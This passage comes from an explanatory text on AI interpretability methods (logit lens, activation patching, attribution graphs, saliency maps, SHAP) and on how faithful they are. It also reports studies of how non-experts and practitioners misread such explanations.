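Here $h_L$ is the final state and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. In the toy network, $J_\ell$ swaps the two numbers, so the lens decodes (1, 2) as "Paris" with 67% probability. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ changes nothing.

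The average includes effects on later positions as well as the current one. According to *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues interpret the highest-ranked tokens as those the model is "poised to verbalize". *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) adds that the ranking reflects what a state tends to produce across contexts, so a listed word may never appear in the answer. The method is also an approximation. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that a Jacobian is accurate only close to the state where it was measured, but the lens averages over many states.

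Fitting a lens takes some work but not much text. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* used 300 passages of 128 tokens. *U-Space* (2026) notes that a fitted lens is specific to one version of a model. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, took most of its lenses from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models. It had to refit the lens for Gemma because the published one was made for the base model, while the study used the version trained to follow instructions. With the wrong lens, the software would still have produced a normal-looking list of words.

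A grid that shows only the top word would also hide most of the evidence used in *Silent Dissent*. The paper counted a hit when the first token of any main word in a name ranked among the top 100, out of vocabularies of at least 128,256 tokens. It then subtracted the hits for an unrelated control name and averaged over layers chosen in advance.

### Activation patching

Both kinds of lens show what a state contains. Activation patching tests whether the model uses it, by copying a state from one run into another:

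1. Run the model on a source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and save the internal states. The answer is "Paris".
2. Run it on a target prompt, "The Colosseum is in the city of". The answer is "Rome".
3. Run the target prompt again, but replace the state at one token and one layer with the saved state from the same layer of the source run.

Lincroft and colleagues copied the layer-20 state for "Tower" onto "um", the last piece of "Colosseum". The model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris", even though the logit lens had ranked "France" first in that state.

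The copied state was therefore enough to change the answer for this pair of prompts. The same information may exist elsewhere in the model, and layer 20 may not matter for other landmarks. To make a broader claim, researchers repeat the test across layers, tokens and many pairs of prompts. They usually plot the change in the output as a line over the layers. The plot is compact but no longer shows where in the text or the network each copy was made.

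### Dictionaries of internal features

Attribution graphs aim to show a chain of steps instead of a single state. Researchers build them from features, which are units in a second network trained to represent the same calculation as the language model. This network has many more units than the original, but only a few are active at once. The graphs cannot use the model's individual neurons, the units inside each layer, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. These features are internal, unlike input features such as a patient's age, and the full set works as a dictionary of concepts.

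A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's internal states from a dictionary of features, while a transcoder reproduces the calculation that a layer performs on those states. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each of its features can contribute to several later layers. The training rewarded accurate copies and penalised having many features active at once. The largest version had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

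Features don't come with names, so a researcher has to label them. The researcher reads text excerpts in which a feature is strongly active, checks which output words it promotes and writes a label such as "Texas" or "say a capital". These labels can be wrong even for simple tasks. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how the model adds numbers, they thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, but it actually detected when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. They noticed the mistake because they could check the feature on every two-digit addition problem. Nobody can check every possible example of a concept like refusal.

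*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists instability between training runs among the known problems of sparse autoencoders, so a second dictionary for the same model may contain different features.

### From features to a graph

To draw an attribution graph for one prompt, the software replaces part of each layer with the transcoder. It adds error nodes for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce and keeps the attention pattern from the original run. Each active feature becomes a node, and each arrow shows how much one feature contributes to another:

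$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

The arrow from a source feature to a target feature has the value $a_s w_{s\to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activity of the source feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the target. If a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 2 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has a strength of 0.5, the arrow has a value of 1. The values of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input.

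Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the software removes the nodes and arrows that contribute least to the output. Ameisen and colleagues report four versions of a graph for a prompt about an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
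| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. A researcher then combines related features by hand into supernodes, which become the boxes of the final diagram. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this step, but no automatic method could produce all the groupings they needed.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to the Dallas prompt. In its diagram, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "say Austin". The diagram also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both of the routes that the heatmap could not distinguish.

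Because the graph describes a substitute for the model, Lindsey and colleagues treated it as a hypothesis and tested it on the model itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". These tests are good evidence for the "Texas" step, but they do not confirm every arrow in the graph.

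### How often the graphs give an answer

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried. Their published examples, which they call a biased sample, come from these successes. In one example, the model picks a rhyming word before it starts a line of verse. They found features for such planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the model may not have planned ahead, or the dictionary may have lacked the right features.

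Some failures come from the fixed attention pattern. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph linked the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. In another test, a request for malware, written in scrambled letters, produced a graph made up almost entirely of error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

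The substitute can also work differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested a substitute for a small 18-layer model, using the largest transcoder and no error nodes. Where the original predicted the correct word with less than 80% confidence, the substitute chose the same word 50% of the time. Adding error nodes makes the substitute's outputs match the original's exactly on a given prompt, but the two may still reach them by different steps. The number of arrows also depends partly on the method. For one prompt about capitals, the average path had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer, so a reader can't count arrows to find out how many steps the model took.

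### Human labour and automatic labels

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates that a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. In May 2025 the company released its software for making these graphs from openly available models, with a viewer on Neuronpedia (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). This let more people produce graphs, but they still had to interpret them.

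In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) estimated that annotating a graph takes a researcher one to two hours, and gave the work to GPT-5 mini instead. The model described each feature and grouped the descriptions into supernodes, at a cost of about 5 to 60 cents per graph. It found the intermediate place for 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. The researchers then produced graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets and had another language model select the ten most promising, two of which turned out to be interesting.

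Patel and colleagues also compared the automatic groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs. A language model read a group's description and had to pick which of ten features belonged to that group. It succeeded 81% of the time for automatic groups similar in size to the human-made ones, and 67% of the time for the human-made ones. This test measures whether descriptions fit their groups, not whether a person would understand the diagram. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to show the steps researchers already knew about.

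Other projects base the labels on different evidence. *ADAG* (2026) describes a group by the words that activate it and the outputs it promotes in the graph, instead of by typical text excerpts. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tests features on a set of related prompts, but only for two-step factual questions in one small model. All of these methods reduce the work of making a diagram, but a non-expert would still need to know that a person or a language model chose the groupings shown as boxes.

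### Why using these pictures takes expertise

Before they built PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop on the logit lens with 13 philosophy graduate students who had no background in machine learning research. Ten said they were "not at all" or "slightly" familiar with heatmaps. The students struggled to connect the grid of layers and tokens with the residual stream, and several asked for a more direct display of how each token changed from layer to layer.

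Nine of the ten participants who completed the exercise still saw signs of potentially interesting behaviour. One gave the model a list of male and female job titles that ended with "pilot" and found "steward" ranked highly in several middle layers, before the final layer produced "co", presumably for "copilot". This participant was unsure how to draw firm conclusions about the model from such results.

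Much of the difficulty is in writing a suitable prompt. The logit lens works best when the natural continuation is a single predictable token. If the prompt ends with a complete sentence, the next token may be punctuation, and if the answer has several tokens, the grid shows only part of it. An extra space at the end of the prompt can change the result. Patching requires two such prompts, which should differ as little as possible but lead to different answers.

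A failed patch is also hard to interpret. If the answer stays "Rome", the relevant information may be at another layer or token, so a researcher would check those next. A beginner may just as reasonably suspect a bad prompt or a broken tool. Even when the answer changes to "Paris", the result applies only to one state in one pair of prompts, and users won't see that limit on the screen unless the designer adds it.

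### PatchLens and its trial

PatchLens places the words from the logit lens on a grid with arrows that follow the residual stream. To patch a state, the user drags a cell from one prompt's grid onto the other's. Guided exercises supply tested prompts. The plain logit lens gives less accurate readings than a fitted one, but Lincroft and colleagues chose it partly because each model would need its own fitted lens and partly because users would have to understand an extra step.

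Lincroft and colleagues piloted the first version with ten philosophy students from a later cohort. Nine completed the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Their average score was 51.9, below the benchmark of 68 for acceptable usability. Two participants lost confidence in the tool after extra spaces at the end of their prompts led to misleading output. The researchers fixed that problem and added a step-by-step introduction and more explanations.

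The main trial included 61 adults, recruited online, with no formal background in AI. Of these, 32 were randomly assigned to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer, a popular teaching tool that runs GPT-2, a small older model, in the browser. Transformer Explainer shows how text flows through the model's components and lets users change the input, but not an internal state. In an earlier study by Cho and colleagues, people who used Transformer Explainer answered conceptual questions more accurately than people who had read a blog post or watched a video.

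| Result | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Average knowledge score, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Average self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Median mental demand, out of 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
| Reported trouble operating the interface | 34% | 10% |
| Reported unfamiliar terms or missing background | 9% | 45% |

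The Transformer Explainer group scored 1.22 points higher on knowledge than the PatchLens group, but the result was inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 points in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens, and the trial was large enough to reliably detect only a difference of 2.20 points or more. One question relied on the term "weights", which only Transformer Explainer taught, and without that question the gap shrank to 0.91 points. The Transformer Explainer group also started with more interest in AI, and the trial did not test what participants already knew.

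The difference in prompts is much clearer, though the tools' designs encouraged different behaviour. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its exercises supplied 18 examples to imitate. Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already entered, and 26 of the 27 prompts its users ran only added words to that sentence. PatchLens users often kept the form of an example and changed its content. One exercise used "Earlier I told you my favorite color" to show that the model has access only to what is in the prompt, and a participant asked about a favourite pet instead.

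PatchLens users rated their understanding slightly higher than Transformer Explainer users did but scored lower, although neither difference is statistically clear. PatchLens's usability score had risen to 59.1 but was still below the benchmark, and 38% of its users reported trouble interpreting the display, compared with 24% of Transformer Explainer users.

The knowledge test covered only what both tools could teach, such as how a chatbot produces text one token at a time. It had no questions about reading a logit-lens grid or interpreting a patch, so the trial did not measure whether anyone understood either correctly. One participant wrote, "I don't think I got it to work," after spending a long time dragging cells between prompts.

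## Whether a picture shows what the model did

Heatmaps, SHAP charts and attribution graphs summarise a calculation that the reader can't see. A radiologist can judge by eye whether the areas highlighted in a heatmap are plausible, but checking whether the model actually relied on them requires testing the model.

Testing faithfulness requires a more exact definition. Let $f(x)$ be the model's score for an image $x$, and let $x_{S\to r}$ be the same image with neutral content $r$ in place of region $S$. The effect of the region is:

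$$\Delta(S)=f(x)-f(x_{S\to r})$$

A map is faithful in this sense if removing regions with larger attributions has larger effects on the score. A developer who wants to know how the score responds to a tiny change needs another definition, and a map can be faithful under one definition but not the other. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) complain in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that researchers often use the term without a strict mathematical definition.

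### A heatmap on the tumour, a model that relies on the marker

Suppose a cancer hospital puts a small metal marker in the corner of its X-rays, and a model learns from X-rays in which most of the cancer cases come from that hospital. Its score is:

$$f=\min(4m,\,2)+0.3\,t$$

Here $m$ is the brightness of the marker and $t$ is how strongly the tissue resembles a tumour, both between 0 and 1. The system flags any score above 1.

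| X-ray | Marker ($m$) | Tumour ($t$) | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, with marker | 1 | 1 | 2.3 | Yes |
| Tumour, no marker | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | No |
| Healthy, with marker | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Healthy, no marker | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

In a gradient map of the first X-ray, the marker's gradient is zero. Its contribution reaches its limit at half brightness, so slightly dimming a bright marker doesn't change the model's output. The tumour's gradient is 0.3. After the software rescales the colours, the tumour is deep red and the marker is blank.

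The map correctly shows how tiny changes to the image affect the score, but removing the tumour would lower the score by only 0.3, while removing the marker would lower it by 2.0. A radiologist would probably trust this map because it highlights the tissue they would have chosen. At a hospital that doesn't use the marker, the system would miss every tumour.

Real models learn similar shortcuts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists studies in which medical models relied on the hospital where an X-ray was taken, the make of an MRI scanner, the letters that mark left and right, chest drains, and a surgeon's pen marks on skin. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) points out that a highly accurate model may still rely on a shortcut, because the shortcut gives correct answers wherever the feature it uses matches the right answer.

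A plausible map can also score well on faithfulness without containing any information about the network. *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, by Müller, Thoß and colleagues, describes a 2023 study in which Liu and colleagues compared maps from four attribution methods with maps of where people had looked. The gaze maps scored much higher on faithfulness to the network than the attribution maps. Either the network used much the same areas as people and the attribution methods failed to find them, or the faithfulness score measured something else.

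### Deleting the highlighted pixels

A deletion test applies the definition above directly:

1. Rank the pixels by their attribution.
2. Replace the top 1% with neutral content.
3. Run the model again and record the score, or its accuracy over many images.
4. Repeat with the next 1%, and compare the decline with that for another method or a random order.

On the X-ray with the marker, deleting the red area lowers the score from 2.3 to 2.0, and the system still flags the image. The small drop shows that the map left out something the system used, but this test can't identify what.

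In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 12 attribution methods for electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They altered the ECGs in 30 steps of 1% and measured how well the networks still separated patients with a diagnosis from those without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The networks scored above 0.95 at the start. Their score fell to about 0.50 when the alterations were based on SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, but only to 0.92 when they were based on Grad-CAM.

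Deletion creates inputs unlike those the model was trained on, so the score may fall because of the damage itself. The shape of the gap can also reveal what was deleted, such as a nodule. Arends and colleagues tried to limit both problems by filling each gap from neighbouring points with a little added noise. Even so, a method that picks scattered points may damage the whole heartbeat, while Grad-CAM's broad patches leave the rest intact. This could explain part of the difference between 0.50 and 0.92.

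Another version, remove and retrain (ROAR), trains a new model on data without the highlighted features, so the altered images resemble its training data. But the new model may learn to use other features, so its accuracy is only indirect evidence about the original model. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) adds that people often need explanations for models they can't access or retrain.

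### Randomising the weights

The best-known test comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so a map that stays the same when the weights become random can't be showing what the network learned. The test has four steps:

1. Make a map with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights nearest the output with random numbers and make the map again.
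3. Continue towards the input until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

Adebayo and colleagues removed, in 17 stages, what Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, had learned. They also tested smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed, even when nothing learned was left in the network.

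The outline of a bird was still visible in the integrated gradients map after several stages of randomisation, so someone judging by eye would have thought the map had passed the test. But the pattern of positive and negative values lost all correlation with the original almost immediately. The outline remained because this method multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and a reference, which lets the shapes in the photograph show through even when the gradients are noise.

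In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet integrated gradients still produced pictures with recognisable digits. The researchers also ran an edge detector, a simple filter that finds sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Its pictures closely resembled some of the saliency maps.

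Later work has disputed how much a failed sanity check proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the task and the data. In its experiments, each image contained several objects, but only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps differed from those of a random network.

Passing this test also proves little. The misleading map of the tumour would pass, because its gradients would change with the weights. The X-ray heatmaps of Chapagai and colleagues passed a partial version of the test but were poor at identifying false alarms. Developers still use the test for new designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to an image model with built-in maps, and those maps changed greatly when the weights were randomised.

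Arends and colleagues repeated the randomisation test on one ECG network, which makes it possible to compare the two tests.

| Method | Performance after altering 30% of the ECG (lower is better) | Similarity to original map after full randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | about 0.50 | Some remained |
| Plain gradients | about 0.65 | Some remained |
| DeepLiftSHAP | about 0.65 | Near zero |
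| Grad-CAM | 0.92 | Near zero |

SmoothGrad came first in the deletion test but did not fully pass the randomisation test. Grad-CAM fully passed the randomisation test but did not come first in the deletion test. A manufacturer could choose whichever test its product does well on and truthfully report a good result.

### Planting a known shortcut

Nobody knows what the correct map looks like for a real model, so researchers build a model whose shortcut they know. They add a mark, such as a small square, to many of the training images with a given diagnosis, and train the network. They then remove the mark from some test images and add it to others to confirm that the network depends on it. Once they have confirmed this, they check whether the maps highlight the mark.

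The maps may contain the evidence without anyone noticing it. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), researchers added artificial noise to ECGs at a rate of 50% and trained a network on them. They then used software that groups similar attribution maps so that unusual groups stand out. The altered ECGs formed a group, but it looked like normal behaviour because the network relied so heavily on the noise. The researchers saw the shortcut more clearly when they examined the network's internal units, a few of which responded to the noise and stood apart from the rest.

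A method that finds a planted square may still miss other shortcuts. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* describes an earlier experiment with both a red square and faint noise spread over the whole image. The network picked up the noise in its early layers and the square in later ones. Because the noise is everywhere, a heatmap has no single place to mark. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* mentions an even harder case, in which models for Alzheimer's disease used traces of a patient's sex and race that people could not recognise in the brain scans.

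*RoentMod* (2025) criticises heatmaps as a way to look for shortcuts because experts have to review large sets of them by hand. It favours editing the X-ray with an image generator and running the model again. Erasing the marker in the example would lower the score from 2.3 to 0.3, which would show how much the score depends on the marker without using a heatmap. But generators can make unrequested changes, such as adding a medical device, so somebody has to check the edited images.

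### Disagreement between methods

A developer who doubts one method may try another, but the second picture often differs from the first. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used these tools. Twenty-two said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees considered two methods to disagree if they gave different top features, ranked them differently, or gave a feature opposite signs.

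The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One was COMPAS, which has seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants. They measured, among other things, the share of top features that two explanations have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|\text{top}_k(A)\cap\text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

Agreement on COMPAS was fairly high by this measure, but it could not have fallen below 0.6, because any two lists of the top five out of seven features share at least three. Stricter measures showed less agreement. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were in roughly opposite order for several defendants.

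In a comparison of the top 11 words in news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same word the same rank less than 10% of the time. For photographs, the results depended on the size of the image pieces the methods worked on. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both used large patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which used single pixels, had practically no correlation (0.001).

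In a separate survey, 25 people compared conflicting charts and chose which one they would rely on. They often explained their choice by the method's reputation or by how well the chart matched their intuition, which is a judgment of plausibility. Krishna and colleagues also report that, when asked about their daily work, 12 of only 14 people (86%) described either a personal rule of thumb or no way to resolve a conflict.

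Arends and colleagues found the same problem in 2026, with generally low correlations between maps from different families of methods. They also trained ten networks for each diagnosis that differed only in their random starting weights. All were accurate, but maps made by the same method for the same ECG had an average correlation of only about 0.5 between networks.

Two maps can disagree without either being wrong. Two methods may measure different things, as two SHAP charts do when they use different reference populations, and two networks may have learned different things. But a cardiologist who sees only one map cannot tell how different another would have been.

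*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree about it. This could make the pictures less confusing, but methods can agree and still be wrong. For example, two gradient-based maps would both miss the marker.

### What the impossibility results prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that readers cannot reliably answer some questions about a model from a SHAP or integrated-gradients chart. The proof covers every method with two properties. The first, completeness, means that the features' contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference average. The second, linearity, means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's contribution depends only on its own function.

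Two models that use only blood pressure illustrate the proof. Both predict a 30% risk for a patient with a blood pressure of 140, and both predict 10% on average for the reference population. Near 140, the first model's prediction rises with blood pressure and the second's falls. Completeness requires both charts to give blood pressure 30 − 10 = +20 points. The chart therefore can't show the patient whether slightly lower blood pressure would reduce the predicted risk, as it would in the first model, or increase it, as it would in the second.

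Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a test with two kinds of correct answer. Specificity is how often the reader is right when the first possibility holds, and sensitivity is how often the reader is right when the second holds, each measured on the least favourable model. For any way of reading the chart:

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

Guessing by coin flip already reaches 1. The result holds only for models flexible enough to behave one way on data close to the patient's and another way elsewhere, which includes ordinary neural networks but excludes purely linear models.

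This result covers the worst case, so real charts could still be useful most of the time. The researchers therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested how well each method's explanations predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The datasets were small and standard, and the tests concerned changes near one case, which suits gradients. The results are still strong evidence against reading a positive SHAP bar as "more of this would raise the risk".

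*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. "Complete" appears to mean that every feature gets a place. Suppose a model uses nearly identical blood pressure readings from both arms. One training run may rely more on the left arm and the next on the right. A faithful ranking changes between the runs, while a stable one has to misrepresent one of them or declare a tie. The paper includes proofs checked with Lean 4, a program that verifies each logical step. This check makes a mistake in the reasoning unlikely, but it can't confirm that the paper's 14 assumptions fit a particular model.

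### The argument against pictures made afterwards

All these methods are post-hoc, meaning that they explain a finished model from the outside. The argument that people should not trust them runs as follows:

1. A model can be accurate and still depend on a shortcut that will fail elsewhere.
2. People look at the picture partly to find out whether this has happened.
3. Models that behave very differently can produce the same picture.
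4. A person cannot see from the picture whether it is faithful.
5. Different methods give different pictures, and no accepted rule says which one to believe.
6. Therefore the picture alone is not good evidence that the model works properly.

The evidence for the first, fourth and fifth premises is strong. The third holds as a mathematical possibility for SHAP and integrated gradients, but how often it matters depends on the model and the question. The conclusion that a picture cannot prove a model is safe is therefore sound, but people can still use the picture as a clue. For example, an engineer who sees a bright corner on a map might check for a marker.

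Some researchers reply that better tests can make post-hoc pictures reliable. Haufe and colleagues want developers to state precisely what problem each method should solve, then test it on artificial data for which the right explanation is known. This would avoid much of the guesswork in deletion tests, though a method could pass these tests and still fail on X-rays.

Another reply is to use methods with guarantees. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model many times on altered inputs and checking whether the output changes. If the output can't change faster than the input, the chance of detecting a real effect of one feature after $n$ random tries is:

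$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the smallest change in output that matters, $\delta$ is the range of the feature the test covers, and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\delta=0.05$ and $L=1$, five tries give a detection rate of 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The number of tries needed grows very quickly with more features. For a marker of only ten pixels, the researchers estimate roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. The guarantee also depends on knowing $L$, which is difficult for a large network.

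### Models simple enough to be their own chart

Cynthia Rudin argued in a 2019 article that for high-stakes decisions, developers should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead. One type is a scoring system. For example, a heart-risk score might give 3 points for smoking, 2 for being over 55 and 1 for high blood pressure, with a table that converts the total into a risk. Another is an additive model, which draws one curve for each feature and adds up the values read from them. In both cases the chart is the model itself, so it accurately shows how the model reaches its result. A plain additive model can't represent features that reinforce each other, as age and smoking did in the earlier SHAP example, unless the developer adds a separate chart for the pair.

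Readers can still misunderstand a perfectly faithful chart. Haufe and colleagues discuss suppressor variables, which improve a prediction although they have no connection with the outcome. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure by 20 points, and normal blood pressure is 100 plus half a person's age. A good model would calculate:

$$\text{score}=\text{blood pressure}-0.5\times\text{age}-100$$

The model uses age only to work out what blood pressure is normal, so a 60-year-old with a pressure of 150 and a 40-year-old with 140 both score 20, which indicates the disease. The chart correctly shows a negative weight for age, but a patient could easily conclude that getting older protects against the disease. SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients also assign importance to variables used only for this kind of adjustment. Haufe and colleagues therefore argue that faithfulness to the model is not enough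 if people want to learn about the disease, and that simple models share this limitation.

Krishna and colleagues trained four kinds of model on two tables of data. Their results don't support the usual objection that simple models are less accurate.

| Model | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84% | 74% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 83% | 69% |
| Random forest | 82% | 75% |
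| Neural network | 84% | 70% |

Logistic regression converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability, so a chart can show its weights directly. It matched the neural network on COMPAS and was slightly ahead on the credit data, but only by eight people in a test set of 200, which could be chance. The researchers were studying explanations, not trying to build the best possible models, and two small datasets can't establish whether the result holds for larger tables or newer networks. Still, the results show that a developer should try the simple model before assuming it will be worse.

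Interpretable models are harder to build for images than for tables. A nodule can appear anywhere in a lung, so the pixel in row 100 and column 120 has no fixed meaning, and a weighted sum of pixels would work badly. Krishna and colleagues note that complex models such as deep networks are often more accurate than simpler ones, which is a large part of why people explain them afterwards. The interpretable alternatives for images are themselves neural networks, with built-in patch maps or comparisons with stored examples. They show the last steps of the calculation more directly, but many layers lie underneath, so they lack the full transparency of a scoring system. The evidence on how much accuracy they lose is also less clear than for tables.

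### Why checking a picture takes a specialist

Arends and colleagues took all 12 of their methods from the Captum package, which can produce a map in a few lines of code. To evaluate the maps, they trained 90 networks and generated more than 1.5 million maps. This took so much computing that they limited the test set to 250 patients and ran the randomisation test on only one network.

A specialist also has to decide which question the picture should answer, choose a test that fits it, and judge whether a poor result comes from the model, the method or the test. Knowledge of machine learning may not be enough. In the hospital marker example, the decisive test is to erase the marker and run the model again, but the person most likely to suspect the marker is a radiographer who knows which hospital uses it.

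## What untrained readers understand from the pictures

Developers often give pictures to non-experts because a picture seems to need no training. The reasoning behind this has three steps:

1. People can read pictures without training.
2. A visual explanation is a picture.
3. Therefore people can read a visual explanation without training.

Anyone who knows dogs can recognise one in a photograph, because the photograph looks like a dog. But people have to learn what the pressure lines on a weather map stand for, even if they recognise the coastline underneath. They also have to learn what the colours in a heatmap stand for, even if the photograph underneath is familiar, because the colours show a calculated quantity that doesn't look like anything. A heatmap is a picture only if the word "picture" includes charts and diagrams, and people can't understand all of those without training.

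Untrained readers may also not realize that a red patch on a photograph of a dog is hard to interpret, because the photograph itself is familiar. The philosophy students who tried the logit lens, by contrast, could tell that its grid of layers and tokens was new to them.

### What a reader has to know already

Each kind of display requires some knowledge that it doesn't supply. The table includes counterfactuals, which describe a small change to the input that would have changed the model's output.

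| Display | What the reader has to know | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Colour marks influence on one score, and blank areas may have mattered too | "The disease is here and nowhere else" |
| SHAP chart | Bars measure a difference from the average prediction for a reference population | "My age gives me 15 points of risk, whoever I'm compared with" |
| Ceteris-paribus profile | The line shows the model's output, not what would happen to the person | "If I stop smoking, my risk falls by 20 points" |
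| Bar chart of overall importance | Length shows how much a feature matters, not in which direction | "A higher value means a higher risk" |
| Counterfactual | The features it mentions are not necessarily the most important | "Only my glucose and weight matter" |

The base value, the average prediction from which the bars start, is especially easy to overlook. Without it, a reader can't tell what the differences shown by the bars are relative to. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman and colleagues asked readers of six kinds of chart which parts had helped them most and least to understand the model. Only 16 people named the base value as most helpful, while 52 named it as least helpful.

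People may also mistake importance for cause. A chest drain, for example, can raise the score for a collapsed lung without causing the collapse. The model may also have used unmarked areas, since Grad-CAM removes evidence against the chosen class and other displays leave out small contributions. Even if the model ignored an unmarked area, that area can contain evidence that would help the reader. *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching* (Wazzan, Wright and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software that matches photographs of hotel rooms. For two photographs of the same hotel, the heatmap highlighted the headboard and lamps. Both rooms also had similar artwork, which the software had not relied on but a person could use to confirm the match. For two different hotels, the heatmap highlighted the decorative scarves on the beds,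 although their stripes were different. Red marked areas that the software found similar, even if they showed different objects.

### Reading more into a chart than it contains

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. They showed 200 adults in the UK explanations of a model that predicts the risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose, insulin and body mass index (BMI). About half saw a logistic regression and half a decision tree. Both models are simple enough for the explanations to match them exactly, so the researchers could rule out misleading attributions as the cause of wrong answers.

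Each participant saw four explanations in random order: the model itself, a bar chart of overall importance, a counterfactual, and a coloured map of how the prediction changes with two of the measurements. For each explanation, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation contained the answer to only one of the statements.

For example, one statement about the bar chart was that increasing a person's BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk. The right answer was "cannot infer", because the bars showed only how much each measurement mattered. A statement about the coloured map was that BMI and glucose were the most influential of the model's seven measurements. The map could not show how these two compared with the other five, because the researchers had picked them at random.

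Participants understood the bar chart and the coloured map best, but these displays also misled them most. People who drew unsupported conclusions were more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer". Some participants may have avoided that answer because they felt a survey question should have a definite one, but this alone wouldn't explain why the easier displays caused more mistakes. Xuan and colleagues relate the problem to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to feel they understand something much more deeply than they do.

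Earlier researchers had found that people over-generalise from a chart about one case to the whole model. Xuan and colleagues found that people also do the reverse, drawing conclusions about one person from a chart about the whole model.

Training in data science does not reliably prevent people from misreading visual explanations. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues reported that data scientists misread SHAP charts and the charts of additive models, which are tools for their profession. Kaufman and colleagues also cite research in which practitioners trusted visualizations too much and wrongly dismissed suspicious results.

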